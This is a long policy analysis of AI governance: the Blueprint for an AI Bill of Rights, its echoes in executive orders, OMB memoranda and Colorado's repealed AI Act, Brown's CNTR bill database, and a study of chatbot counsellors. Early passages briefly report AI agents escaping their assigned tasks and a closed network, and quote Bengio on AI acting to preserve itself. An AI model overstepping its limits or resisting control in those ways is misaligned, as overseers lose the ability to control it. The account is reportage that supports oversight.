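A harder problem is that guardrails can catch bad behaviour without removing its cause. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Alignment means that a system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend. Car safety laws work partly because engineers know how to build good brakes. OpenAI is still developing the training it hopes will make agents stay within their tasks. A law can't require a remedy that nobody has, but it can require a company to keep a system switched off until the company shows that the system is safe. That may be the most useful thing rules like Venkatasubramanian's could do here.

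Existing law partly determines who pays when an AI agent causes harm. Keith's *Panel* (2026) quotes Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, as saying, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." A victim could sue a company for negligence if its failure to take reasonable precautions led to the injury. The speakers on that panel thought liability would be harder to establish where several parties had modified an open model, or where nobody had intended the harm. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October. Under the bill, both the builders of agents and the businesses that run them could face civil and criminal liability for hacking. The article also says that one large AI provider's contracts make business customers "solely responsible" for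 the AI's mistakes.

### Which harms should Congress deal with first?

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, argues that even a small chance of an AI catastrophe deserves serious attention because the damage could be so large. If a safety rule halved the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill a million people, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, it would save an average of 500 lives a year (1,000,000 × 0.0005). In almost every year the rule would seem to have done nothing, and a legislator who counted only harms that had already happened would reject it.

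This argument depends on a starting figure that nobody knows. If the chance is one in a million, the same rule saves one life every two years, and agencies would do more good by spending the money on checking benefits programs. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that extinction by a rogue AI is an extremely unlikely scenario that rests on dubious assumptions, while research has already documented real, preventable harms. It adds that work on those harms would also create several chances to reduce the larger risk.

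That is a good reply to someone who would neglect present harms to prevent extinction, but a weaker one to Matheny, whose warnings about cyberattacks and pathogens did not depend on AGI or extinction. The senators could have taken his advice without deciding whether AGI was possible. Venkatasubramanian's answer suited Peters's question, but the choice between AGI and present harms left out many dangers in between.

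People who disagree about the distant future often want similar precautions now. Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, blames recent harms on reckless experiments and wants AI companies to follow common-sense safety protocols. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack is much more pessimistic, and wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. In a May 2026 newspaper interview, Bengio said that agents should leave digital trails and that it should be clear who controls them (*AI pioneer calls for digital trails and clearer accountability for AI agents*, The Straits Times, 2026). Venkatasubramanian could have put both measures on his list. Bengio also warned in the interview that AI systems smarter than people would win if nobody knew how to control them and they acted to preserve themselves.

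Givens's organisation, the Center for Democracy and Technology, has largely kept to her position. In Between The Lines' *AI Potential Danger Provokes Calls for Development Slow Down, Regulation*, the center's Miranda Bogen says it is concerned with what people experience today and so hasn't focused on AI that improves itself. But she thinks both problems arise because companies decide too quickly and leave no time to reduce the risks. If she is right, a law that gave companies a reason to slow down and test would help with both.

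The best argument for starting where Venkatasubramanian wanted to is that an agency that had spent three years enforcing rules on testing and reporting would have had inspectors, legal powers and some experience when OpenAI's agents escaped. It would still have needed different experts, because someone who can audit a hiring tool for bias may not be able to tell whether an agent will break out of a closed network. But Congress passed no such rules, so his prediction that they would adapt has never been properly tested.

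### Will good governance create jobs?

Hassan asked Venkatasubramanian and Givens what the government should do about AI at work. Venkatasubramanian recommended training, especially for people who don't already have access to it. He said that AI displaces workers because its makers promise too much. In his account, employers buy systems that are supposed to replace people, and the systems "cause more problems than they deserve" because nobody supervises them properly. He argued that good governance would create more jobs because the systems would need people to look after them.

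Some cases in his own field support him. Reviewing Michigan's fraud accusations, or promptly answering the claimants the identity check rejected, would have taken more staff.

But overpromising can explain only the jobs that employers cut for software that doesn't work. If a program does the work well, the promise was true and the worker still loses the job. His explanation therefore becomes less plausible as AI improves. Job-loss figures alone can't test it, because firms that replace workers with software lay people off at first whether or not the software works. The difference appears later, when the firms whose software failed have to hire people again.

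The prediction about new jobs also has a problem, because governing a program adds jobs overall only if supervising it takes more people than the work once did, and then an office would have little reason to buy it. Suppose 100 clerks each decide 20 claims a day. A program replaces them, and the law requires a person to review every refusal. If the program refuses 600 of the 2,000 daily claims and a reviewer can handle 40, the office needs 15 reviewers. Even with five more people to test the program and investigate complaints, the office has only 20 new jobs to replace the 100 it cut.

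Total employment could still rise if lower costs led to many more decisions, or if the savings paid for other work, but the cause would be growth rather than governance. The 20 new jobs might also go to people with technical training instead of the former clerks, which makes his advice about access to training more convincing than his forecast.

Givens was more concerned about the people who keep their jobs. She described warehouses where software directs workers' every movement, which could make the work much worse even if a warehouse employs as many people as before. She wanted regulators to treat this as a health and safety issue.

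### His later statements

Venkatasubramanian's public remarks since the hearing suggest that his view has changed little. At a Brown event in 2023–24, he repeated that "AI is not magic" and said that its direction is not inevitable, according to Brown Alumni Magazine (2024). Brown University's *Brown computer scientist on generative AI's opportunities, threats* (July 2025) reported that he considered many fears about AI overblown, after mentioning fears that it would eliminate jobs or take over the planet. He also helped write National Academies advice that state and local governments avoid extreme hype about both AI's promise and its dangers, according to CNTR, the Brown research centre he directs.

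Venkatasubramanian told the senators that he could imagine a future in which people with resources and power control the world through algorithms and "the rest of us are left behind." He returned to this theme in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about how AI and corporate surveillance undermine democracy. Both warnings concern people who control the technology, whereas in the Hugging Face attack the people in charge had lost control of it.

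These statements are too brief or too general to show how he would now answer Peters, and none deals with agents that leave their assigned tasks. But he does take agents seriously as a research subject. According to *CNTR in the news*, he and his doctoral student Victor Ojewale won the best-paper award at a workshop on evaluating them.

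## How later orders and laws used the Blueprint's ideas

When Venkatasubramanian asked Congress for a law in March 2023, he said that some of the ideas had already appeared in executive orders "in both the Biden and Trump Administrations." The Trump order was presumably Executive Order 13960, which is almost two years older than the Blueprint. A rule can therefore agree with the Blueprint without being based on it.

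Shared principles are especially weak evidence of influence, because so many people had already written similar ones. Friedler and Selbst cite a 2019 survey of 84 sets of AI principles, more than half of which included transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, which roughly match the Blueprint's five principles. Since 2019, Canada has had a directive on automated decisions in government that requires more notice, explanation and human oversight for systems with higher risk scores. Venkatasubramanian and Friedler had helped write a set of principles for accountable algorithms in 2016.

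Copied text is much better evidence of the Blueprint's influence than a citation or a similar idea, since two drafters rarely choose the same long phrase by chance. A citation shows that the drafters knew the Blueprint, but they may have mentioned it only out of courtesy. A similar idea alone shows very little.

### Executive Order 14091

President Biden signed Executive Order 14091, on racial equity, on 16 February 2023, about four months after the Blueprint came out. The order clearly copied text from the Blueprint's definition of algorithmic discrimination. In the White House's *Executive Order on Further Advancing Racial Equity and Support for Underserved Communities* (2023), the term covers cases in which automated tools "contribute to unjustified different treatment or impacts disfavoring people" on the basis of race, colour or another listed characteristic, whether actual or perceived.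 The same nine words appear in the Blueprint's definition, in the White House's *Algorithmic Discrimination Protections*, followed by nearly the same list of characteristics. *Fast Company*, quoted by the CCC Blog, rightly called the wording "almost verbatim".

The order made two substantive additions to the definition. The phrase "actual or perceived" covers a white applicant whom a hiring program marks down because his name is more common among Black people. The order also added "limited English proficiency" to the list of characteristics, so a benefits website that fails people who read little English can fit the definition without any argument about their national origin.

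The order made little use of the definition, however. It directed agencies to use AI and automated systems "in a manner that advances equity", but on algorithmic discrimination itself, it only told them to "consider opportunities" to protect the public. EPIC's *President Biden Signs Executive Order Advancing Racial Equity* overstated this when it said that the order explicitly directed agencies to prevent and address algorithmic discrimination. It also said that the order explicitly adopted the Blueprint's definition, but the order adopted the definition without mentioning the Blueprint.

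The order also applied in full only to the departments and agencies it listed. It "strongly encouraged" independent agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, to comply. The EEOC was not on the list either.

Venkatasubramanian quoted the order approvingly in his testimony three weeks later, but he also wanted to cover private companies, which an order about federal agencies could not do.

### Executive Order 14110

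Biden's broad order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, cites the Blueprint by name. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) counts it among the "important steps" that the administration had already taken on civil rights. That could be mere courtesy, but a later passage is more than that. It told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety, including, where appropriate, six "derived from" the Blueprint and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework:

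- consulting the public
- assessing the quality of data
- assessing and reducing disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination
- giving notice that AI is in use
- monitoring systems after release
- providing human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions.

All of this was voluntary for agencies under the Blueprint, and the order began to make it mandatory. But the six practices leave out some of the Blueprint's recommendations. For example, they require notice that AI is in use but not an explanation of its decisions, and they omit the Blueprint's limits on collecting personal data.

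Much of the order had little to do with the Blueprint. It took its definition of AI from an existing statute, though Venkatasubramanian had thought governments shouldn't need a definition. It also dealt with large models that might help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. These dangers were closer to those in Matheny's testimony than to any of the Blueprint's five principles.

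### The 2024 memorandum on federal AI

OMB issued its memorandum, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, the last day the order allowed. Any influence the Blueprint had must be in the memorandum's contents, because two statutes, from 2020 and 2022, already required OMB to write one. OMB also released a 26-page draft two days after Biden signed the order, so staff must have started well before.

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) overlaps considerably with the Blueprint. It divides the systems that need safeguards into "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. Friedler and Selbst compare OMB's definition of rights-impacting AI with the Blueprint's rule for which systems it covers. Both list the same three groups of interests in the same order: civil rights, equal opportunities, and access to important resources or services.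 Both illustrate the first group with free speech, voting, and protection from discrimination, "excessive punishment" and "unlawful surveillance". OMB added some items, such as human autonomy, insurance and transport, and left out honest information about goods and services.

The practices in the memorandum and the Blueprint also share wording. Both documents say testing should show whether a system will work in its "real-world context" and should follow "domain-specific best practices, when available". Both provide for "timely human consideration" through a "fallback and escalation system". The memorandum therefore copies some of the Blueprint's wording, and the order that required the memorandum had cited the Blueprint.

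Washington Technology's *New White House policy mandates safeguards for federal AI use* (2024) reported that the policies followed both the Blueprint and the NIST framework. Some of the practices could have come from the NIST framework, but the list of protected interests probably did not, because the framework leaves each organisation to decide which risks matter.

Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the memorandum, so she is not a neutral witness. Anyone can check the comparison, but if some of the same people worked on both texts, the shared sentences may show that they reused their own work, rather than that the Blueprint persuaded other officials. Still, OMB accepted the sentences and required agencies to follow them, which the people who wrote the Blueprint could not have done on their own.

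### What OMB changed

OMB had to define which systems were covered more precisely than the voluntary Blueprint did. The Blueprint covers any automated system with the potential to "meaningfully impact" people. OMB required the system's output to be a "principal basis" for a decision or action, and the ACLU noted that the effect had to be "legal, material, binding or similarly significant". OMB also listed particular uses that agencies should presume to be covered, so officials could check most systems against the list.

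The memorandum's "principal basis" test left a possible loophole. Suppose a caseworker reads a fraud score along with four other documents before stopping someone's benefits. The scoring program has contributed to the decision, so the Blueprint's definition of algorithmic discrimination could apply. Under the memorandum, the agency could argue that the score wasn't a principal basis for the decision and skip the safeguards.

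OMB defined AI, but it addressed part of Venkatasubramanian's objection by saying that no system is "too simple to qualify" for lack of technical complexity. Friedler and Selbst point out that the definition therefore covers logistic regression, which the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to estimate patients' health risks. It still excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. This odd boundary, which the EU's AI Act shares, means that a benefits formula is covered if a computer learned its weights from old cases, but not if an official chose them.

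Data privacy nearly disappeared from the memorandum, which says that it doesn't address issues, such as privacy, that arise with any software. Friedler and Selbst cite anecdotal evidence that some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 already did everything necessary. Another OMB office was responsible for privacy, which may have discouraged the drafters from writing new rules about it.

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt the practices or stop using the systems, although each agency's chief AI officer could grant waivers. They also had to report more about risks in their public inventories of AI, which Venkatasubramanian had criticised for containing so little information. The 2024 inventories listed more than 2,000 uses. The ACLU called the memorandum an important step, "but only a step", because it left harmful uses by national security agencies and state governments largely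 unchecked. A state handled Dana's claim, so the memorandum couldn't have helped with it.

### The revocations of January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Orders 14091 and 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Order 14091, which contained the copied definition, had lasted 23 months, and Order 14110 had lasted less than 15. The Blueprint had no legal force, so he did not need to revoke it. The National Archives keeps it on a copy of the Biden White House website, labelled as historical material "frozen in time".

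M-24-10 remained in force after the order ended, because OMB had issued it separately and the statutes of 2020 and 2022 still required some guidance. Three days later, Trump told OMB to revise it within 60 days. The replacement, M-25-21, came out on 3 April 2025. By then, agencies had worked under the compulsory practices for about four months.

Friedler and Selbst found more continuity than they had expected. The new memorandum has the same definition of AI, the same chief AI officers and the same rule that agencies must stop using a system that doesn't comply. It merges the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI, which covers mostly the same systems. The practices compare like this:

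| Practice | March 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Impact assessment, with independent review | Required; had to show that AI suited the task better than alternatives | Required; compares AI with the agency's existing process |
| Monitoring after release | Required | Required |
| Training and oversight of staff who run the system | Required | Required |
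| Reducing disparities | Required for unlawful discrimination, harmful bias and reduced equity | "Appropriate mitigations" for harmful effects, including breaches of civil rights law |
| Telling people when AI has affected them negatively | Required for rights-impacting AI | Removed |
| Opting out | Required for rights-impacting AI | Removed |
| Human review and appeals | Required where practicable | Kept |
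| Public feedback | Where appropriate | Where appropriate |

Some of the changes may only be editing, because the new memorandum is about a third shorter. For example, the requirement to monitor for discrimination partly repeated a general requirement to monitor. But OMB also removed every use of the words "equity" and "bias", which is hard to explain as saving space. Friedler and Selbst reasonably conclude that OMB meant to weaken the protection against discrimination. Later that month, Trump's order against disparate-impact liability narrowed what the administration counts as unlawful discrimination, so an agency could more easily argue that an unintended racial disparity needs no remedy.

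Removing individual notice also weakens the appeals that OMB kept. In the invented example where testing, notice and review each work half the time, three in eight errors remain. Without notice, review never starts and only testing can prevent errors, so four in eight remain. The real loss is probably smaller for benefits, where the Constitution may require notice anyway, as it did in Idaho.

The list of uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact also became shorter. It no longer includes software that detects cheating or monitors students online, which was one of Venkatasubramanian's examples in the Senate. Such software could still count as high-impact under the general definition, which includes access to education, but an agency would have to decide that itself.

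Friedler and Selbst attribute the continuity mainly to the government's need for practical guidance. An executive order may say that AI should be reliable, but an official who buys a chatbot or a program for detecting invasive bullfrogs needs to know how to put that into practice. Rewriting all the instructions would also have taken a lot of work. Some of the same people were involved, too. Lynne Parker, the deputy head of OSTP when the new memorandum came out, had worked on AI there under both Trump and Biden.

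Testing and monitoring would probably have survived without the Blueprint, because Trump's own 2020 order had said that government AI should be reliable and regularly monitored. The features more particular to the Blueprint, such as opting out and reducing disparities that the law doesn't forbid, mostly did not survive. The best evidence of the Blueprint's lasting influence is the duty to provide human review and appeals, which is not among the nine principles of the 2020 order. Agencies may not be complying, however, given what the Treasury's inspector general found at the IRS in 2026.

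### Colorado's 2024 Act

Colorado went further than the federal government by trying to regulate private companies. Its 2024 AI Act covered systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. It required companies that built or used these systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies that used them also had to assess their effects, tell people about the AI, give reasons for an adverse decision, and allow an appeal with human review where technically feasible.

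The Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination resembles the Blueprint's, but it is even closer to that in AB 331, a 2023 California bill that didn't pass:

| | Blueprint | Order 14091 | California's AB 331 | Colorado's Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | automated systems | automated systems | automated decision tool | AI system |
| Role in the harm | contribute to | contribute to | contributes to | results in |
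| Harm | unjustified different treatment or impacts | unjustified different treatment or impacts | unjustified differential treatment or impacts | unlawful differential treatment or impact |
| "Actual or perceived" | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Limited English | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Reproductive health | no | no | yes | yes |

All four texts also use some form of the unusual verb "disfavor". The Blueprint is the oldest of them, so the wording very probably started there. But Colorado's drafters don't seem to have taken it directly from the Blueprint, because their text shares too many later changes with the California bill. They most likely got it from bills that legislators in different states copied from one another.

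The definition in Colorado's Act was therefore copied, though indirectly. The rest of the Act contains similar ideas, but there is no proof that they came from the Blueprint. The Act doesn't cite the Blueprint, but it does name NIST's framework, and a company that followed the framework could use that in its defence. Colorado also had its own experience, having passed a law in 2021 against unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms. Venkatasubramanian's testimony cited an article from his centre at Brown about how the state was carrying out that law.

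Replacing "unjustified" with "unlawful" gave courts a definite standard to apply, which the Blueprint hadn't done. A lender could defend a disparity that existing law permits. But a definition based on other laws covers less if legislators or judges narrow those laws.

### Delay and replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 Act despite having "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The state later moved the Act's start date from February to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) confirms that the 2024 Act will never take effect. There is therefore no evidence of whether it would have reduced discrimination or what it would have cost companies.

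The new law removes the duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that it also drops impact assessments and risk-management programmes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes what remains as requirements for openness and documentation, and rights for consumers when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about them. The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

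Colorado has kept much more of the Blueprint's principles of notice and human recourse than of its protection from discrimination. This is a serious loss, because one person's notice can't reveal a pattern. In the earlier example, an employer selected 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Each rejected woman might receive a truthful letter about her work experience, but someone would have to compare the groups to see that women were selected at 0.6 times the rate of men. Existing civil rights law still applies, but the new law no longer requires companies to check for discrimination in advance.

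The new law improves on the Blueprint in one respect, by setting out in more detail who is responsible. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's comparison, liability under the old Act was joint and several, which generally means a victim can recover the full amount from any company at fault. Under the new law, each company is liable only for its own share, and a developer is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised or agreed to in a contract. If a landlord uses a mailing-list program to screen tenants, the program's developer should usually escape liability. The landlord is the better person to hold responsible, because the landlord chose to use the program that way.

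Colorado also stopped regulating "high-risk artificial intelligence systems" and now regulates "automated decision making technology". The new term more likely came from California's privacy regulator, which uses almost the same term in rules from 2025, than from the Blueprint. The Blueprint's "automated systems" is a similar idea, but a link between the two has not been proven.

CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports broad support for the repeal from both parties, and the chief sponsors included Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic senator who had also sponsored the 2024 Act. Republicans in Washington therefore don't fully explain the repeal, though federal pressure and complaints from companies were part of the background.

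### California's ban and the other bills of rights

In September 2026 California banned firing decisions made by AI alone. The Blueprint had likewise asked for a person to consider high-risk decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, before they take effect. But the word "alone" suggests that the ban may have been modeled on European data-protection law, which restricted decisions based solely on automated processing years before the Blueprint. The Blueprint deliberately included systems that only contribute to a decision. Without copied text or a citation to show that California drew on the Blueprint, the ban counts only as a similar idea.

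The ban's effect will depend on what the human manager does. An employer could have someone approve each dismissal the software recommends, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that this person would miss many mistakes. The ban will protect workers better if managers have time to look at other evidence and feel free to disagree with the software.

In the 2023–24 session, New York legislators proposed a "New York artificial intelligence bill of rights", with rights to safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, agency over data, an explanation, and a human alternative. The title alone wouldn't prove a link to the Blueprint, but the bill also copied most of the Blueprint's definition of an automated system. The bill, which followed the Blueprint more closely than any other, didn't pass in that session.

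In December 2025, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, also proposed an AI bill of rights. It included parental controls on children's use of chatbots and limits on using people's names and likenesses without consent. The proposal overlapped with the Blueprint in places, such as telling people when they are dealing with AI, but otherwise they share little besides the title. The phrase "bill of rights" is much older than either, so the shared title isn't evidence that the proposal drew on the Blueprint.

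### Federal attempts to override state laws

A valid federal statute overrides conflicting state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove that part.

Trump then tried to do by executive order some of what Congress had refused to do by statute. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal money for broadband. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so unless a state gives in first, the administration has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

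The order singled out Colorado, saying that the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects. This concern has some basis, because when Feldman and colleagues fully repaired the German credit records, the predictions became no better than chance. But Colorado banned only unlawful disparities and required reasonable care, so a lender with an accurate model and a good business reason would have had a defence. In the hospital case, the change that reduced the disparity also made the scores a more accurate measure of need.

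The federal campaign seems to have had an effect even without a statute. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links Colorado's change of course to worries about overregulation, and cites the administration's pre-emption efforts and the EU's agreement to delay parts of its AI Act as signs of the same worries. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* mentions a federal legal challenge and heavy criticism from industry. These accounts can't show which pressure mattered most. Polis had doubts from the beginning, and legislators had tried to amend the Act in 2025, before Trump's order.

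If Congress overrode state laws without writing protections of its own, people would lose the only new rules about automated decisions that apply to private companies in general. Supporters of a single national rule reasonably complain about the cost of following fifty different laws, which is a good argument for a federal standard. A federal statute could pre-empt state laws and still protect people by including Venkatasubramanian's six requirements.

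### Was he right that change would come bit by bit?

In October 2022 Venkatasubramanian expected agencies, state legislators and advocates to make progress through separate steps, and thought that aiming for one comprehensive law might have produced nothing. He predicted very well how the Blueprint's ideas would spread. Within 18 months, two executive orders and a binding memorandum had used them, and a Colorado law followed two months later. Congress still hasn't passed a comprehensive law.

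He was less clear about how easily such steps can be undone. A single presidential order revoked both of Biden's orders, and the people they protected had no say in it. The memorandum did better because Congress had required guidance on the subject, but a new administration could still decide what the guidance said. Colorado's statute was also undone, though only after two years of argument and a vote.

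He seems to have understood part of this by March 2023, when he welcomed Executive Order 14091 and then asked Congress to "enshrine these ideas in legislation". This is consistent with his forecast, since he could expect small steps and still want a law that makes them harder to reverse. But gradual change worked best where the government was regulating itself. A president can order an agency to test its software, but a private landlord or employer has to do so only if a legislature or a regulator with the necessary powers makes a rule. Those rules have been the slowest to arrive, and Colorado's were narrowed the fastest.

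## The centre at Brown and its later work

Venkatasubramanian built a research centre at Brown University whose work now includes studying AI legislation. In October 2022, soon after leaving Washington, he told The Brown Daily Herald that he wanted a centre for new research, new ways of teaching and work with community groups. Leah Rosenbloom, a doctoral student who was helping him set it up, saw it partly as "a resistance" to technology designed to make money or control people. Venkatasubramanian told *Fast Company*, as quoted by the CCC Blog, that he wanted to go "beyond critique" and find new ways to build technology.

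### Name, people and money

The centre's official name is the Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign, or CNTR. Venkatasubramanian often shortens it to the Center for Technological Responsibility, and the ACLU calls it the Center for Tech Responsibility. The centre is part of Brown's Data Science Institute, where he is deputy director.

The centre has no clear opening date. Venkatasubramanian already called himself its director in his statement to the EEOC on 31 January 2023 (*Testimony of Suresh Venkatasubramanian*). Two years later, Polhemus (2025), in *Putting People First*, still described the centre as new and counted more than two dozen affiliated researchers and students. CNTR's *People* page still listed Venkatasubramanian as director in November 2026. It also listed three staff and nine core collaborators, whose subjects include history, anthropology and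 philosophy as well as computer science. Most of the other people listed were students.

Less is known about the centre's funding. The MacArthur Foundation's *CNTR AISLE Portal Makes Sense of AI Policy Bills in the US* names the centre as a grantee but gives no amount, and the Media and Democracy Fund pays for part of its work on legislation. Brown also has a $20 million grant from the National Science Foundation for ARIA, an institute that studies AI assistants for mental and behavioural health. Ellie Pavlick, who leads ARIA, is one of CNTR's listed contributors, but that doesn't show that the centre has a formal role in the institute or receives any of its funding.

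### Who finds the harms

Venkatasubramanian had asked Congress to fund sociotechnical research, which studies a program and the people around it as one system. If an engineer reported that a fraud detector was right 95% of the time, a sociotechnical team would also ask whether clerks have time to check the other 5% and what happens to claimants in the meantime.

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Venkatasubramanian, Friedler, Selbst and two colleagues described several mistakes that designers make when they ignore how and where people use a tool. In the framing trap, designers check that a risk score is fair but forget that judges may follow it for some defendants and ignore it for others. In the portability trap, they move a tool to a new setting and assume that it is still fair.

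In March 2023 Venkatasubramanian told the Senate that such research, together with journalism and advocacy, had uncovered all the harms he listed. Most of his cases fit that description. Journalists reported on the delivery-van cameras, a students' association raised concerns about exam software, and academics measured the racial disparities in health care and tax audits. The Idaho formula fits only if a lawsuit against the state counts as advocacy.

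But his examples support the claim less than they seem to, because he took them from public sources, which leave out faults that companies find and quietly fix. Some organisations do find their own faults. Amazon's hiring tool marked down the word "women's", and the company's own engineers noticed the bias before reporters heard of it. In Michigan, the state's own review counted the false fraud accusations.

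Access to data also seems to matter at least as much as the kind of research, as in the study of tax audits. The cases therefore support Venkatasubramanian's demand for outside testing more strongly than they support any one research method.

### Counting and comparing AI bills

The centre began working on legislation in 2023. Venkatasubramanian co-authored a study it did with the ACLU, *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1,804 bills introduced in Congress and the states between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. The researchers searched for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "facial recognition". They excluded budget bills, bills that mentioned the subject only in passing, and bills from Puerto Rico, which are generally in Spanish.

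A program sorted the bills into topics by the words that tend to occur together, and the researchers merged these topics into seven groups. One bill could belong to several groups. The largest groups dealt with AI-generated content such as deepfakes (542 bills) and with task forces to study AI (531). Only 319 bills, about 18% of the sample, were in the group on duties for companies that build or use AI, such as audits, impact assessments and notice. That group is the closest to what Venkatasubramanian had asked Congress for.

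Pham and colleagues also looked for text copied from three model bills, which are templates for legislators to adapt. One came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, another reportedly from the human-resources software company Workday, and the third from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group. They counted a bill as highly similar to a template if it contained matches of 80% or more for at least ten of the template's sentences. Twelve bills were highly similar to the Lawyers' Committee's template, nine to Workday's and four to the Council's.

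The measure of a match is roughly

similarity = 1 − (characters added or removed)/(characters in both texts).

California's AB 331 has the phrase "unjustified differential treatment or impacts", and Colorado's 2024 Act has "unlawful differential treatment or impact". Turning one into the other takes 14 changes, and the two phrases have 86 characters in total, so they are about 84% similar. The study compared only sentences of at least ten words, but a long sentence with the same substitution would easily count as a match, even though "unlawful" made Colorado's definition depend on other laws. The method is useful for finding related bills among many, but somebody still has to read them to catch such differences in meaning.

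A match also doesn't show who copied whom. Four bills from 2023 matched the Lawyers' Committee's template, which came out in December of that year. The committee may have borrowed from those bills, or legislators may have revised them after it came out, since the researchers used the latest version of each bill. Because the search started from three templates, it would miss most copying between ordinary bills.

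The researchers also looked for loopholes by drawing an arrow from each defined term in a bill to every other term that its definition uses. If the arrows from a term lead back to it, the definition is circular. The decades-old Fair Credit Reporting Act contains such a circle. A "consumer report" has to come from a "consumer reporting agency", which is a business that supplies consumer reports. Data brokers have used these definitions to argue that they are not such agencies and that some of the Act's requirements don't apply to them.

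### The public database

In March 2026 the centre opened the CNTR AISLE Portal, a free database of AI bills. At the launch, the database listed more than 5,000 bills, and the centre had evaluated about 100 of them (CNTR, 2026). Seventeen undergraduates and five graduate students did the evaluations, answering nearly 160 mostly yes-or-no questions about each bill. A bill's profile gives the percentage of "yes" answers on each subject, such as data protection, bias or the labour force (Brown University, 2026).

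These percentages measure how much a bill covers, not how strong it is. If there were 25 questions about accountability, a bill that requires a study, a public register, staff training and many reports might get 15 yeses, or 60%. A bill that only bans firing by software and lets workers sue might get two, or 8%, though most workers would probably prefer it.

The centre deliberately avoids grading bills. "This is not advocacy," Venkatasubramanian said in The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers launch database breaking down world of AI legislation* (2026). That describes the database's answers better than its questions, because choosing the questions means deciding what a law on AI ought to deal with. Tomo Lazovich, who leads the policy team, told the newspaper that they also wanted to think about "what should be in some of these bills". The ACLU, which is openly an advocate, had endorsed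 one of the bills that its study with the centre examined in detail.

Using an earlier version of the questionnaire, CNTR reported that no bill covered every subject and that many dealt with accountability and bias but left out personal data or labour. Definitions of AI were becoming more alike, so many legislators had evidently not followed Venkatasubramanian's advice to leave the term undefined.

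### Chatbots as counsellors

Researchers affiliated with the centre have also studied what happens when people use chatbots as therapists. In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, which Venkatasubramanian did not co-write, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) followed seven peer counsellors for 18 months. The counsellors were trained in cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people question harmful thoughts. They wrote instructions telling models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to act as counsellors, tested the models on themselves in 110 sessions, and met weekly to discuss the results.

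Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 simulated sessions. To make these, the researchers took transcripts of real sessions between two people, gave a model the client's words, and had it write the counsellor's next reply.

Iftikhar and colleagues sorted the problems into 15 kinds of ethical violation. In one simulated session, the chatbot reinforced a client's belief that her father wished she had never been born. When another client wrote about being lonely and depressed, the chatbot replied that it was "unable to provide the help that you need" and suggested talking to a professional or someone trusted, but gave no crisis number. A peer counsellor found that the system often flagged messages about abusive women as breaking its rules, but not a message about an abusive man.

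The study is good evidence that these failures happen, but it doesn't measure how often. Brown University's press release, *New study* (2025), overstated the findings by saying that chatbots "routinely" violate ethical standards. The clients in the transcripts were also talking to a human, so the simulations can't show how they would have reacted to the chatbot. Iftikhar acknowledged that human therapists can make the same mistakes, but she said the difference is that licensing boards can hold therapists to account.

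One of the violations depends on the philosophical view that a language model has no self that could understand anything. The researchers therefore counted phrases such as "I understand" as deceptive. Someone who thinks a comforting phrase is harmless can reject that classification and still accept that a chatbot should give a suicidal person a phone number.

All the models in the study are now old, but *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) found similar problems in seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, tested in a Chinese setting. The models broke ethical rules in 87% of the scenarios about consent, service arrangements and crises, and in 51% of those about confidentiality. The scenarios targeted particular rules, so the rates in ordinary conversations are probably lower.

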